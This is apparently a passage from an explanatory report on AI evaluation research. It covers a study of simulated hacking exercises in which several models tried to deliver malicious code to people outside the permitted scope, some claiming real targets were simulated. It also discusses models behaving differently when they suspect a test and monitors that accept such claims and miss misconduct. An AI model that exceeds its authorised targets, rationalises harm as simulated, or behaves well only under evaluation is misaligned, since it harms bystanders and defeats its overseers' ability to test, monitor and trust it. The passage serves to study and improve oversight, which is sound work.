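To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a summary of the model's failed attempts so far. They measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons models gave for not doing so.

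| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
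| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more skilled model with the same attitude might carry it out. A developer who looked only at the score would consider them equally safe.

All of these results come from simulations. GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret. It might have been more careful with real people. But Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model describes everything as simulated.

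### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, so that the test understates the danger. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models did so much more often and attacked much less. Better training could explain the improvement, as Anthropic believes, but so could a greater ability to recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate the two explanations.

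The problem has since become worse. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Mythos 5.2 and the related Fable 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does, but if it suspects this most of the time, testers have few cases in which it appeared to believe the situation was real.

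In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 1,000 tests, sees no misconduct, and finds that in 960 of them the model considered that it might be in a test. If all 1,000 count as evidence about ordinary use, the true misconduct rate is unlikely to exceed 0.3%. If only the other 40 count, the rate could be as high as 7%. Even some of those 40 may not count, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

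Testers most need to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic examined models' internal activity and found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In discussing these figures, cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. UK AISI faced the same uncertainty in an earlier study of whether models would sabotage safety research, where it could not rule out that they were behaving differently because they knew about the test.

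If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, testing just delays the harm until deployment. Anthropic's audits before release did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed in the summer's incidents. Anthropic has since added an exercise that can't be solved within the rules, to see whether a model will stop rather than break them.

Developers can also monitor a model in use and may catch what the tests missed. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Motivated reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a false claim that the target is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, the monitor Anthropic used to review transcripts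 would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in the company's own incident.
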